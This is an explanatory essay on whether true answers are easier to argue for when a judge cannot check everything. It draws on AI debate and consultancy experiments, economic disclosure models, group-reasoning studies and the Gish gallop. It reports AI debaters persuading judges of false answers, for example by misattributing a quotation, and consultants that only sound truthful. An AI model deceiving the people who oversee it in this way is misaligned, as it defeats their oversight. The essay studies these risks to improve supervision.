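# Does truth keep a persuasive advantage when arguments exceed the listener's ability to check them?

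## What would it mean for truth to have a persuasive advantage?

The truth advantage is how much more often a speaker persuades a listener when defending the true answer to a question than when defending a false one. People who defend free speech or trial by opposing counsel tend to assume this advantage exists, and since 2018 several proposals for supervising AI systems have explicitly relied on it. The assumption seems safe for short arguments about familiar matters, where the listener can test each step, but less safe for a proof that runs to hundreds of pages or a dispute over documents that only the two parties have read. Such arguments exceed the listener's checking budget, meaning the time, knowledge and access to sources available for testing them. Researchers call the listener in these cases the judge, whether the judge is a person or an AI system.

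In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models argue about science-fiction stories before human judges who could not read them. One question was what a character called Paul was doing in Tangier. In the story, two visitors to Earth compare jobs: Paul is researching for a "meat trust" whose customers think human flesh a delicacy, and the narrator is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The first debater correctly answered that Paul was after protein, and quoted Paul's line. The second quoted the narrator's line but attributed it to Paul. Each insisted that the other was wrong about who had said what. Software highlighted any quotation that matched the story, so the judge knew that the words were genuine, but not who spoke them. The judge took the highlighting as a reason to trust the second debater and chose the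 wrong answer, with 55% confidence. Straight after the speech about tourists, Paul frowns and complains that the practice could spoil good meat. The first debater never quoted this passage, which might have settled the matter.

### Old optimism and old doubts

In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says that true and just things naturally tend to prevail, so when judges decide wrongly the fault lies with the speakers. He adds that true things are practically always "easier to prove and easier to believe in". He would have blamed the first debater in the Tangier case, and Khan and colleagues read the case in much the same way, as a poor choice of quotation that the debater then kept repeating. But Aristotle is discussing arguments about matters that everyone can understand and that belong to no special science, made to an audience that cannot "follow a long chain of reasoning". He therefore advises speakers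 to keep the chain short and let hearers supply the familiar steps. For example, to show that Dorieus won a crown, it is enough to say that he won at the Olympic games. Aristotle also concedes that even the most exact knowledge will not easily convince some audiences, because there are people whom one cannot instruct. His claim is therefore hard to extend to long arguments that cannot be shortened.

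The most famous statement of the optimistic view comes from *Areopagitica*, Milton's 1644 argument against the licensing of books: "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" The words "free and open" matter because Milton's complaint is that licensing prevents such an encounter. In a less often quoted passage a few pages later, he admits that to eyes dimmed by prejudice and custom, truth can at first look "more unsightly and unplausible than many errors". Listeners might therefore side with the error if the encounter ends too early.

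Two centuries later, in *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill called the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat until they become commonplaces. The Reformation, he wrote, broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. Mill was writing about force rather than bad argument, so he does not directly contradict Milton. But for Mill, truth's advantage is that people will keep rediscovering a true opinion after others have suppressed it, until one of the rediscoveries comes at a more tolerant time. Because that advantage depends on many attempts over centuries, it is little help to a judge who hears a case once and has to decide that day.

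### Three ways to exceed a checking budget

A listener can lack access, time or knowledge without lacking the other two. In the Tangier case the judge lacked access, because the debaters had a source that the judge could not read. This is an information gap. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had used the same design a year earlier, with human as well as AI debaters. Its stories averaged 27,700 characters, and by the end of a typical debate between humans the judge had seen 3.5% of the text. A judge cannot work out the rest by reasoning, but evidence that debaters cannot fake, such as the highlighted quotations, helps. Khan and colleagues accept that without such evidence a debater with the false answer could make up a different story.

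Sometimes the judge is allowed to read everything and could understand any page, but doesn't have time to read it all. QuALITY, the reading test used in both experiments, illustrates this. Its makers classed a question as hard when most readers given 45 seconds with the story got it wrong and readers given unlimited time got it right. Michael and colleagues also penalized extra rounds in their debates. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge had placed on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round the judge had requested. Without some such penalty, the debaters could eventually have revealed the whole story, and the judge's problem would have become the amount of text rather than hidden evidence.

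A judge with every document and unlimited time may still be unable to tell a sound step from an unsound one. Khan and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry of capability, and give the example of a stronger language model debating before a weaker one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, set up a version with human judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules). The judges did not know the field, though no text was withheld from them.

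A large fraud trial probably strains all three parts of the budget. The distinction still matters for reading the evidence, because a remedy for one shortage may do nothing for another. Certified quotations, for example, would not have helped a lay judge understand biochemistry.

### Debate and consultancy

Measuring a truth advantage takes a controlled set-up, and researchers mostly use two. In one, debate, two speakers argue for opposed answers, or one attacks the other's answer, and each tries to win over a judge who is trying to decide correctly. Khan and colleagues ran three-round debates in which both debaters wrote at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds, with a limit of 150 words per argument. The hope, which Michael and colleagues take from the 2018 proposal for AI debate by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, is that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

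In a consultancy, a single speaker argues to a judge with no opponent. A coin toss decides whether the consultant defends the true answer or the false one. The judge can ask questions, and the consultant gets twice a debater's word limit so that the judge has about as much to read per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline to compare with debate, and meant it to represent a worst case of the common practice of training AI models on human ratings of their answers. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training produces a model that only sounds truthful.

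*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tells judges in consultancy to "reason from absence": they should reject the consultant's answer if the consultant would have had stronger arguments for a true one. This is sound advice for a judge who knows how strong the case for a true answer should look. A judge who can check only a little usually does not know this, and cannot easily tell a consultant who has no contrary evidence from one who is withholding it.

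### Advantage, accuracy and skill

It is easy to confuse the truth advantage with judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer. For a consultancy with two possible answers the relation between them is exact. Let t be the rate at which the consultant wins when defending the true answer, and f the rate at which the consultant wins when defending the false one. In half the cases the consultant has the true answer, and the judge is right whenever the consultant wins. In the other half the consultant has the false answer, and the judge is right whenever the consultant loses, since the only other answer is the true one. So

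accuracy = ½ × t + ½ × (1 − f) = ½ + (t − f)/2.

The difference t − f is the truth advantage. How persuasive the consultant is overall, the average of t and f, does not appear.

A judge can be more accurate with a less persuasive consultant. If a consultant wins 90% of the time with the true answer and 80% with the false one, the judge's accuracy is ½ + 0.10/2, or 55%. If a weaker consultant wins 60% with the true answer and 40% with the false one, accuracy is ½ + 0.20/2, or 60%. A high average win rate limits how accurate the judge can be. The first consultant wins 85% of cases on average, so even if it never lost with the true answer, it would have to win 70% of the time with the false one to keep that average, and accuracy could not exceed 65%. If a consultant always wins, the judge's accuracy is exactly 50%.

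A similar pattern appears in data from Michael and colleagues. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right 74% of the time if it had the true answer and 87% if it had the false one, so it won only 13% of the time with the false answer. The formula gives an overall accuracy of 80.5%, and the reported accuracy was 80%. Human consultants won 40% of the time with the false answer, and overall accuracy was 74%. If the coin tosses came out about even, they must have won roughly 88% of the time with the true answer. The humans were thus more persuasive than GPT-4 on both sides, and their judges were less accurate. With 76 sessions in one group and 96 in the other, the difference in accuracy could be chance, but its direction is consistent with the arithmetic.

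Debate removes the ceiling that a persuasive consultant puts on accuracy. Suppose two equally skilled debaters meet and the one with the true answer wins at rate p. Then a debater wins at rate p with the truth and 1 − p with the falsehood, so the truth advantage is 2p − 1 and the formula gives an accuracy of p. The two win rates always average one half, so the debaters cannot both win more often by becoming more eloquent. This does not guarantee that p is above one half.

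A truth advantage measured with today's speakers may grow or shrink as speakers improve, and the direction can depend on the set-up. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

### Two confounds

A measured truth advantage can appear even when the arguments have no effect, because the true answer may be more plausible to begin with. Suppose a judge would pick the true answer 60% of the time without hearing any arguments, and ignores the consultant completely. The consultant will then "win" 60% of the time when arguing for the true answer and 40% of the time when arguing for the false one. These are the same figures as the weaker speaker's above, and they give a truth advantage of 20 percentage points.

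The 60% figure comes from the experiments of Khan and colleagues, where it was the accuracy of human judges who saw only the question and the two answers. That baseline rested on 24 questions, so some of the excess over 50% may be luck, but it is a reason for caution about using fiction as a control. Michael and colleagues chose invented stories so that judges could not know the answers beforehand, and in 91% of their debates the judges began with probabilities between 45% and 55%. People who report having no idea may still guess better than chance, perhaps because wrong answers written for a test look different from right ones.

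One remedy is to ask judges what they believe beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) grouped judges of claims about COVID-19 by their prior beliefs and reported results for each group. Carro and colleagues (2026) designed their study so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Judges who then read a debate improved from 41.3% accuracy to 57.6%.

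The other confound is that speakers may argue better for what they believe. Mill thought they do. He wrote that it is not enough to learn opposing arguments from one's own teachers, and that one must hear them "from persons who actually believe them". If speakers mostly believe true things, an apparent advantage for truth in an experiment may be an advantage for sincerity. A speaker who was honestly mistaken would then argue for the false answer just as well.

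*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence of a belief effect in AI models. The researchers asked four models about moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion, putting each question five times and then rewording it. They kept the 145 questions on which every model held its position after the rewording, and treated those stable positions as the models' beliefs. When the models then debated one another before an AI judge, all four were more persuasive when arguing for the side they had favoured, and the same pattern appeared in consultancy. Oddly, a second AI judge comparing single arguments rated those that went against a model's belief as clearer and more relevant, so the sincere side's advantage did not come from quality as that judge rated it.

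The same experiments also bear on the first confound. When a question was repeated, the judge tended to pick the same side whoever argued for it, with agreement between 78% and 86% depending on the set-up. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs caused this. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if one side had better arguments available to any competent speaker.

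Because these questions have no agreed answer, the study isolates the effect of belief and cannot measure a truth advantage. Experiments on questions with known answers can measure one, but they have trouble separating it from the effect of belief, since AI models have usually had training that favours honesty. Khan and colleagues noticed that their models often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. Separating the two effects would require speakers who sincerely believe false answers to argue on both sides before judges whose starting opinions are known.

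## Why would true claims be easier to argue for?

A speaker with no beliefs about a question might still find the true answer easier to defend than the false one. More of the genuine evidence may support it, and it will not contradict facts the listener knows. Listeners may also be able to tell a good reason from a bad one once they hear it. These explanations are plausible, but each assumes that the listener has a particular ability.

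### Evidence that speakers can hide but not forge

Economists have studied speakers who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, such as a company that is allowed to keep its audited accounts private but not to alter them. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant evidence. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the listener is well informed and strategically sophisticated, and is not generally enough if the listener lacks either quality.

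A used-car dealer, for example, has an inspection report that scores a car from 1 to 5. Each score is equally likely, and each point is worth $1,000. The buyer knows the dealer has the report and offers the car's average value given what the dealer has shown. A naive buyer infers nothing from silence and offers $3,000 for a car without a report. Dealers with a 4 or a 5 then show their reports, while dealers with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet and get more than their cars are worth. A sceptical buyer realizes that only scores of 3 or below would stay hidden, and offers $2,000 for an unreported car. A dealer with a 3 now gains by showing the report. Silence then implies a 1 or a 2, so the offer falls to $1,500 and a dealer with a 2 shows the report too. Only a dealer with a 1 has no reason to show it, so the buyer can infer the score from silence.

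A naive buyer can do equally well if someone with the opposite interest also has the report. Suppose a rival dealer wants the buyer to offer as little as possible for this car. The first dealer reveals any score above 3, and the rival reveals any score below 3. If neither speaks, the car is worth exactly the $3,000 that the naive buyer offers. Milgrom and Roberts likewise found that sufficiently opposed interests can make up for a listener's lack of knowledge or sophistication. Opposed interests matter more than the number of speakers, since ten salespeople who all earn commission on the same car have no more reason than one to produce a bad report.

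The sceptical buyer's reasoning also depends on knowing that a report exists. Suppose half of all dealers never had their car inspected and cannot prove it. Even if buyers allow for concealment, an unreported car is now worth about $2,570 on average, because most of the silent dealers have uninspected cars of every quality. A dealer with a 3 still shows the report, but dealers with a 1 or a 2 can stay silent because buyers cannot tell them from dealers who have no report. The problem is worse when the listener does not know what to ask for. *Strategic Argumentation* mentions a patient who does not know which factors should matter when choosing a treatment, and whose doctor may profit from one of the options. Such a patient cannot become suspicious when the doctor fails to mention a side effect they have never heard of.

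If dealers can forge reports, the result fails. Every dealer prints a 5, and a buyer who knows this learns nothing and goes back to offering $3,000. The rival doesn't help, because the rival prints a 1 whatever the real score, and the buyer cannot tell which report is genuine. The truth advantage was 100 percentage points when forgery was impossible, because a dealer could prove a claimed score of 4 or 5 only if it was true. It is now zero, because the claim is just as convincing from a dealer with a 1 as from a dealer with a 5. More generally, Chakraborty and Harbaugh explain that a speaker who wants the same decision whatever the facts cannot communicate about a single dimension, such as quality, through claims that nobody can verify.

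The software that checked quotations for Khan and colleagues' judges prevented only some forgery of this kind, because it confirmed a quotation's wording but not its speaker.

### Checking one fact out of several

The car buyer has to read only one report, but other decisions depend on several facts, and the listener has time to check only some of them. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) consider an employer who wants to hire a worker only if the worker's average performance in two previous jobs was good enough, but has time to interview only one of the previous employers. Suppose performance in each job is a number from 0 to 1, all combinations are equally likely, and the worker deserves the new job if the two numbers add up to at least 1. An employer who ignores what the worker says, always interviews the first previous employer and hires only if the score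 there is at least ½ will make a mistake in a quarter of cases.

Letting the worker choose the reference can help, because the worker knows which one is better, but only if the employer raises the standard above ½ to allow for that choice. At ½, every deserving worker can pass, but so can half of the undeserving ones, and the error rate is again a quarter. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the best standard is ⅔ and that no other rule, even one that picks the reference at random, does better. Eight-ninths of deserving workers can meet this standard and so can two-ninths of undeserving ones, which gives a truth advantage of about 67 percentage points and an error rate of one in six.

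Their proof relies on a principle that is easy to see with three workers. One did well in both previous jobs, one only in the first, and one only in the second. The employer wants to hire only the worker who did well in both, but all three will claim to have done so, and the employer can call only one reference. Whichever reference the employer calls, the worker who did well only in that job gets hired. If the employer rejects the claim without calling anyone, the deserving worker is not hired. So under any rule, the probabilities of a mistake with each of the three workers add up to at least one. A listener who needs two checks but can make only one will sometimes be wrong, however carefully they choose and however eloquent the speakers are.

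Glazer and Rubinstein had earlier asked, in *Debates and Decisions* (2001), how much an opponent helps such a listener. In their model, five equally important facts each favour one of two debaters, which gives 32 possible states. The debater favoured by at least three facts is right. Both debaters know all five facts and neither can lie, but the listener has time for only two arguments in total.

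Suppose first that only one debater speaks. If the listener accepts any two favourable facts as sufficient, a debater who is right always wins, but a debater who is wrong also wins in 10 of 16 states. A better rule divides the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and requires both arguments to come from the same group. A debater with three favourable facts can always do this, while a debater with exactly two can do it in only four of the ten possible cases. The listener's mistakes fall from 10 states in 32 to 4, or 12.5%, and the truth advantage rises from 37.5 percentage points to 75, although the listener hears no more evidence than before.

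Adding an opponent while keeping the limit of two arguments can increase or reduce the listener's mistakes. If each debater makes one argument without hearing the other's first, the best rule averages five mistakes, which is worse than hearing from one debater alone. If the second debater can reply to the first, the best rule makes three, an error rate of 9.4%. That rule looks arbitrary because, for example, the only successful reply to fact 1 is fact 2, although all five facts carry the same weight. But it lets the listener learn from what the second debater doesn't say. A debater who answers fact 1 with something else probably does not have fact 2.

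Glazer and Rubinstein suspect that people reason like this in ordinary arguments. They asked 38 students in Tel Aviv to imagine a debate about whether education was improving in the world's capitals. Their opponent had just shown that it had got worse in Bangkok. The students had equally good evidence of improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but time to present only one city. Half chose Manila. In another group of 62 students, whose opponent cited Amsterdam, 78% chose Brussels. Glazer and Rubinstein's explanation is that replying with a distant city would sound like an admission that education had also got worse in the city closer to the opponent's example. The students were choosing as speakers, so their answers show what they expected listeners to infer, but not whether listeners actually infer it.

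### Stories that have to fit the facts

A single check can be more powerful if the speaker has to commit to a detailed story first. In another of the 2004 examples, a lawyer argues that a client should go free because two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to investigate only one. The judge can't detect a contradiction from one testimony alone, but can ask the lawyer to report what both witnesses said and then pick one at random to investigate. If the testimonies conflict, the lawyer can report them accurately and will always pass. If they match, the lawyer has to misreport at least one, and the judge will discover this at least half the time, so the truth advantage is 50 percentage points.

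This is a simple case of a familiar argument. A true account already fits every other fact, but a liar has to make a false one fit whatever the listener might test. Suppose the listener accepts any case that passes the test. Let d be the chance that a false case fails it and e the chance that a true case does. Then a speaker wins at rate 1 − e with the truth and 1 − d with a falsehood, so the truth advantage is d − e. In the example of the two witnesses, d was ½ and e was zero.

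The size of d depends on how far a falsehood spreads. If an argument has 200 steps and a listener can check 20 at random, the listener has a 10% chance of finding a single false step. If one lie has forced the speaker into 20 false steps, the chance of finding at least one is about 89%. A lie about where somebody spent an evening may conflict with phone records, receipts and other people's memories, but after an error in the middle of a long calculation, every later step may still follow correctly from the one before. Speakers who can choose their falsehoods will presumably prefer those that conflict with little the listener can check.

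True accounts can also fail tests, because honest witnesses misremember details and a listener who knows little about a subject may mistake a sound but surprising step for an error. If listeners reject true cases for such reasons (e) more often than they catch false ones (d), the truth is at a disadvantage.

An opponent can make a single check far more effective. For the problem with five facts, Glazer and Rubinstein's 2001 paper describes a rule that never produces a mistake. The first debater names three facts as favourable and may lie about them. The second debater wins only by proving that one of the three is unfavourable. A first debater who is right can name three facts that nobody can refute, while one who is wrong has to include at least one lie, so the listener needs proof about only one fact. The same paper summarizes a related result by Lipman and Seppi (1995), who argued that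 very little may need to be provable for listeners to believe one party unless another refutes it.

Such results depend on the opponent knowing where the lie is and being able to prove it to the listener. In the formal theory of AI debate, researchers try to extend the idea to arguments with very many steps. But even in a short debate, an opponent may miss the passage that does not fit, as the first debater did in the Tangier case.

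### Asymmetric weapons

In the Slate Star Codex essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), Scott Alexander calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it is stronger in the hands of the good side than of the bad. Logic favours whoever is right because "when done right, it can only prove things that are true". Alexander classes violence, rhetoric and documentaries as symmetric weapons, which are as useful to one side as to the other. A public health institute can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. If both sides have good film-makers, Alexander expects the films to be equally convincing whatever the facts, so a side that relies on such methods can win only by coincidence.

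The qualification "when done right" is important because someone has to be able to tell whether the logic was done right. A listener who cannot follow the steps may find a fallacy in the style of a proof as convincing as a real proof. For that listener, logic is another kind of rhetoric, which either side can use. Alexander similarly concedes that debate works only on people who argue in good faith and are clever enough to understand the issues, and that it works very slowly even on them. The essay's minimum standards for a productive debate include mutual respect, no cheering audience, and a smartphone within reach, which lets people check a little more by looking up simple facts.

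Alexander also concedes that truth is "a weak signal", which any one person perceives only slightly better than chance. The hope is that the errors of many trustworthy people will cancel out. If 1,001 people judge a question independently, the majority will be right about 74% of the time when each person has a 51% chance of being right, but only about 26% of the time when each has a 49% chance. Large numbers therefore magnify whatever tendency the individuals have, and they help much less if everyone has heard the same misleading argument. A truth advantage could build up over many listeners and many years, but only if individual listeners judge better than chance.

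### Recognizing a good reason

Some of the best evidence that ordinary people can supply it comes from the Wason selection task, a puzzle that only about 10% of people solve alone in its standard version. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards that must be turned over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, though nothing on its other side could break the rule. When Moshman and Geil (1998) asked people to discuss the task in small groups, 70% to 80% solved it, compared with 10% to 20% of people from the same population who worked individually.

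Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber discuss this result in *Reasoning as a social competence*. Their argumentative theory, which Mercier also sets out in *Reasoning serves argumentation in children*, is that human reasoning evolved for finding and evaluating arguments in dialogue. People are biased when they look for reasons to support their own view, but vigilant when they evaluate other people's reasons. This vigilance lets a listener accept a claim from someone they do not trust if the reasons hold up. If the theory is right, people should be much better at judging a solution than at finding one, and the Wason groups fit this prediction.

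*Natural born arguers* explains that the theory also treats argument as essentially cooperative, in that people have to listen to one another and be ready to change their minds. A consultant paid to win is not taking part in that kind of exchange. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, offer some reassurance that people can learn from each other even when their incentives conflict. They replaced discussion of the Wason task with competitive auctions and found that people learned as much as in ordinary groups. But the improvement came from pooled information and feedback from payoffs, and somebody listening to an argument about a distant or disputed fact may never get such feedback.

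Groups might also do well because the people who solve the puzzle are more confident and the others defer to them. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested this with other problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and students had to find the price of the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris worked on three such problems, and after each one they read a short printed argument by an earlier participant, with no signs of confidence or authority. Students switched from a wrong answer in 18 of the 40 cases where they read an argument for the right one, and from the right answer in none of the 35 cases where they read an argument for a wrong one.

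One weakness of this comparison is that students who had already solved the problem may have been better reasoners, and so harder to fool. A later experiment largely addresses this. Participants were told that Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick, and that Paul is married and Patrick is not. They were then asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. Most people say it is impossible to tell, because they do not know whether Linda is married. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she is not, the married Paul is looking at her. Of the 166 online participants who said it was impossible to tell, 65 changed their minds after reading an argument for the correct answer, and 62 of those could then justify it properly. The least confident participants were no more likely to switch than the most confident.

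Trouche and colleagues then asked a new group whether a married person was looking at another married person. This time the tempting answer, that it was impossible to tell, was correct. They showed the group the old argument for "yes", which was now invalid, alongside an argument for the tempting answer. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly changed their mind. On the original problem, the same pair of arguments had led 42% of people with the wrong answer to switch. Even ordinary participants who had given the intuitive answer could tell a valid argument from a similar invalid one.

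The same pattern appeared in face-to-face discussion. When 98 students in Neuchâtel tried the original problem, 22% of those in the analysis solved it alone and 63% after talking in groups of three to five. All 11 groups that had at least one correct member at the start adopted the correct answer, and in five of them a single member persuaded everyone else. In four of the 11, no correct member was among the most confident. The researchers excluded one group, which had abandoned a member's correct answer because it thought "married" and "not married" might not cover widowers or people in civil unions. Afterwards, 39% of the students could solve two similar problems on their own, which means many had not just gone along with the group.

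### What makes an answer demonstrable

Psychologists call a problem intellective if somebody can demonstrate, within a verbal or mathematical system, that an answer to it is correct. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) set out four conditions for demonstrability.

- The group agrees on the system, such as the rules of arithmetic.
- There is enough information to solve the problem within it.
- Members who do not have the answer know enough about the system to recognize the answer when somebody proposes it.
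- The member who does have it has enough ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it to the others.

The puzzle about Paul and Linda meets all four conditions. Three short sentences contain everything relevant, everyone knows what "married" means, and the demonstration takes a few seconds. Long or technical arguments often fail at least one condition. The second fails when there is an information gap, as it did for the judges of the Tangier story. The third fails when a jury hears a dispute about biochemistry, even if the jurors have every document. A proof of several hundred pages may fail the fourth, because its author can demonstrate any one step but nobody has time to hear them all.

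The other reasons to expect a truth advantage also depend on the listener's ability to check. Being suspicious when a speaker withholds evidence helps only a listener who knows what evidence ought to exist and can tell genuine evidence from forged. A false account is risky for the speaker only if the listener, or an opponent whom the listener can follow, might test the part that does not fit. The listener does not have to check everything. The employer who could call only one reference was still right five times out of six, but that employer understood the problem exactly, knew the odds, and could trust the answer. The advantage shrinks if references can lie or the employer cannot understand them, and it disappears if the call reveals nothing.

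Confidence can outweigh correctness even on problems whose answers seem easy to demonstrate. Trouche and colleagues had deliberately chosen problems on which arguments were most likely to matter, and they describe earlier studies with less encouraging results. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) gave pairs of people easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. Some of the people who were right in such studies may have been guessing, so they could not show why they were right. Right answers can also lose because nobody mentions them. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that people who were alone in having the right answer, and were not very sure of it, tended to keep it to themselves.

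## Is it cheaper to make a bad argument than to refute it?

Refuting a false claim often takes more time than making it. In January 2013, the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote on Twitter that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it, a remark now known as Brandolini's law. He had just read Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and then watched a television debate between former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi and the journalist Marco Travaglio. The economist Frédéric Bastiat made a similar complaint in 1845, writing that his adversaries could announce a half-truth in very few words, while showing that it was incomplete took "long and dry dissertations".

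Brandolini did not base his law on measurements. Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law* calls it a general observation that is sometimes wrong, and offers a weaker version: bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create. Individual cases can be far from the law's ratio of ten. Jeff Yates, who covers disinformation for Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a YouTube video about COVID-19 that, by his account, a pineapple importer had made in 15 minutes. Yates had to call experts, transcribe the interviews and write something readable. If three days means 24 working hours, the ratio was almost 100. But people tell such stories because they are striking. A commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog also pointed out that most bullshit never convinces anyone, so nobody bothers to refute it. The claims people do refute have already caught on and may be unusually hard to dislodge.

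### What the cost of a reply does to the truth

Let c be the time it takes to make a claim and r the time it takes to refute one. A speaker with time S can make S/c claims, and an opponent with time T can refute T/r of them. So the share of claims that the judge hears answered is

share answered = (T/S) × (c/r),

or 1 if the opponent has time to spare. If both sides have equal time and Brandolini's ratio is right, the opponent answers one claim in ten.

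Now suppose that the judge cares about only one claim, the opponent does not know which, and the judge accepts the speaker's conclusion unless the opponent refutes that claim. Suppose also that speakers with the true answer make only true claims, which nobody can refute, and that speakers with the false answer make only false ones. Speakers with the true answer then always win, and those with the false answer lose one time in ten. The truth advantage is therefore 10 percentage points, the same as the share of claims the opponent answers. As refutation takes more effort, the advantage shrinks towards zero but does not become negative.

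The truth advantage can become negative if bad refutations are also quick to make. Another commenter on Gelman's blog noticed that the asymmetry disappears for people who do not care whether their counterarguments are valid. Such people can also object to true claims, and if a bogus objection takes no longer to make than a claim, they can object to everything an honest speaker says. A judge who cannot tell these objections from real refutations will then always reject the true conclusion, but will still accept the false one nine times in ten when the opponent is honest and slow, which makes the truth advantage minus 90 points. The assumptions are extreme, but the example shows that slow refutation does less harm than a judge who cannot recognize a refutation.

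### The Gish gallop

Debates about evolution supplied the best-known example of a speaker exploiting the fact that a false claim takes longer to correct than to make. Eugenie Scott, an anthropologist who led the National Center for Science Education (NCSE) in the United States, named the tactic the "Gish Gallop" after the creationist debater Duane Gish. Scott (1994), in *Debates and the Globetrotters*, described events at which a creationist could talk for 45 minutes or an hour and make far more errors than an opponent could correct. A typical claim was that Stephen Jay Gould, a famous evolutionary biologist, had said the fossil record did not support gradual evolution. The claim takes one sentence, but the reply has to explain that Gould was discussing the rate of evolution, not whether it happened, and that a scientist's fame does not make a claim true anyway.

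Suppose the creationist makes one claim a minute for 45 minutes, and the biologist has 45 minutes to reply but needs five for each claim. The biologist can answer nine claims, leaving 36 unanswered. Scott called the result the "Yeah, but..." syndrome. Listeners accept that the creationist was wrong about fossils and radiometric dating, but wonder why the biologist never mentioned polonium halos. If each unanswered claim has a 5% chance of leaving a listener with a doubt, independently of the others, 84% of listeners will leave with at least one. Replying twice as fast would only lower this to 75%. If the rules allowed only five claims, the biologist could answer all of them in 25 minutes.

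Scott's remedy was to limit each exchange to one topic. The creationist would speak for ten minutes, the biologist would reply for five, and the creationist would have two more. Then they would swap roles. On the creationist's topics, the biologist would have less than half as much time as the creationist, so any benefit has to come from the narrower subject. Claims about one topic tend to share assumptions, so a single explanation can answer several of them. Listeners also have less to keep track of. According to Scott, Gish's organization, the Institute for Creation Research, refused this format every time.

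A speaker with the true answer can also use the Gish gallop. In a later definition that NCSE quotes, Scott described the information a galloper presents as "accurate or not". But speakers who verify each claim before making it will have fewer to offer, which puts them at a disadvantage when the audience judges by counting unanswered points.

### When one error is enough

In the same discussion on Gelman's blog, a reader called Kaiser declared Brandolini's law false because mathematicians need very little time to reject obviously wrong proofs of famous unsolved problems, even ones that may have taken years to write. If an amateur spends 200 hours on a proof with 200 steps and a mathematician can check a step in ten minutes, reading the whole proof takes about 33 hours. Because the steps depend on one another, the mathematician can stop at the first one that fails. By contrast, a biologist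 who has refuted one of 45 separate claims still has 44 to go. The mathematician's advantage depends on being able to find the bad step, and some arguments have flaws that nobody can locate with reasonable effort.

A theorem is also precise, so its author cannot easily answer an objection by saying that the theorem meant something else. But a speaker who has called evolution "a theory in crisis" can switch from one meaning of "crisis" to another, and the opponent has to start the refutation again each time.

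The burden of proof can also help critics. A mathematician who finds a gap in a proof does not have to show that the theorem is false, because nobody was obliged to believe it without a proof. Similarly, Gelman argued that it would be hard or impossible to disprove the claim that beautiful parents are more likely to have daughters, but not so hard to show that the evidence for it is extremely weak. Critics lose this advantage when the audience expects them to explain everything, as in Gelman's example of cold fusion, where one anomalous experiment attracted a great deal of attention and other people then had to work out what had gone wrong.

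Even a decisive refutation may fail if the audience cannot see that it is decisive. One of Gelman's commenters described people who conclude that carbon dioxide does not cause warming because Mars is colder than Earth, even though its atmosphere is over 90% carbon dioxide. Pointing out that the Martian atmosphere is extremely thin is enough for a physicist, but someone who has never thought about atmospheric density would first have to learn why it matters, and may not want to.

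The commenters disagreed about Brian Wansink, a researcher on eating habits whose work turned out to be full of errors, mainly because they counted different kinds of effort. Gelman thought that exposing the errors had taken much less effort than Wansink's decades of research. One reader replied that the count should include the work of removing Wansink's conclusions from conventional wisdom, since even people who had never heard of him had absorbed them. Another said that the errors were elementary, and that most of the energy had gone into persuading powerful people to act. Finding a flaw can therefore be much easier than getting others to accept it.

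### Experiments on rebuttal

*Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (2019) reports six online experiments in which Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch measured how much a rebuttal helps. The experiments had 1,773 participants in Germany and the United States. Five were on vaccination and one was on climate change. Participants heard or read an interview with a science denier and were randomly assigned to receive no reply, a reply with facts about the topic, one exposing the denier's rhetorical technique, or one that did both. They reported their attitudes and intentions before and after.

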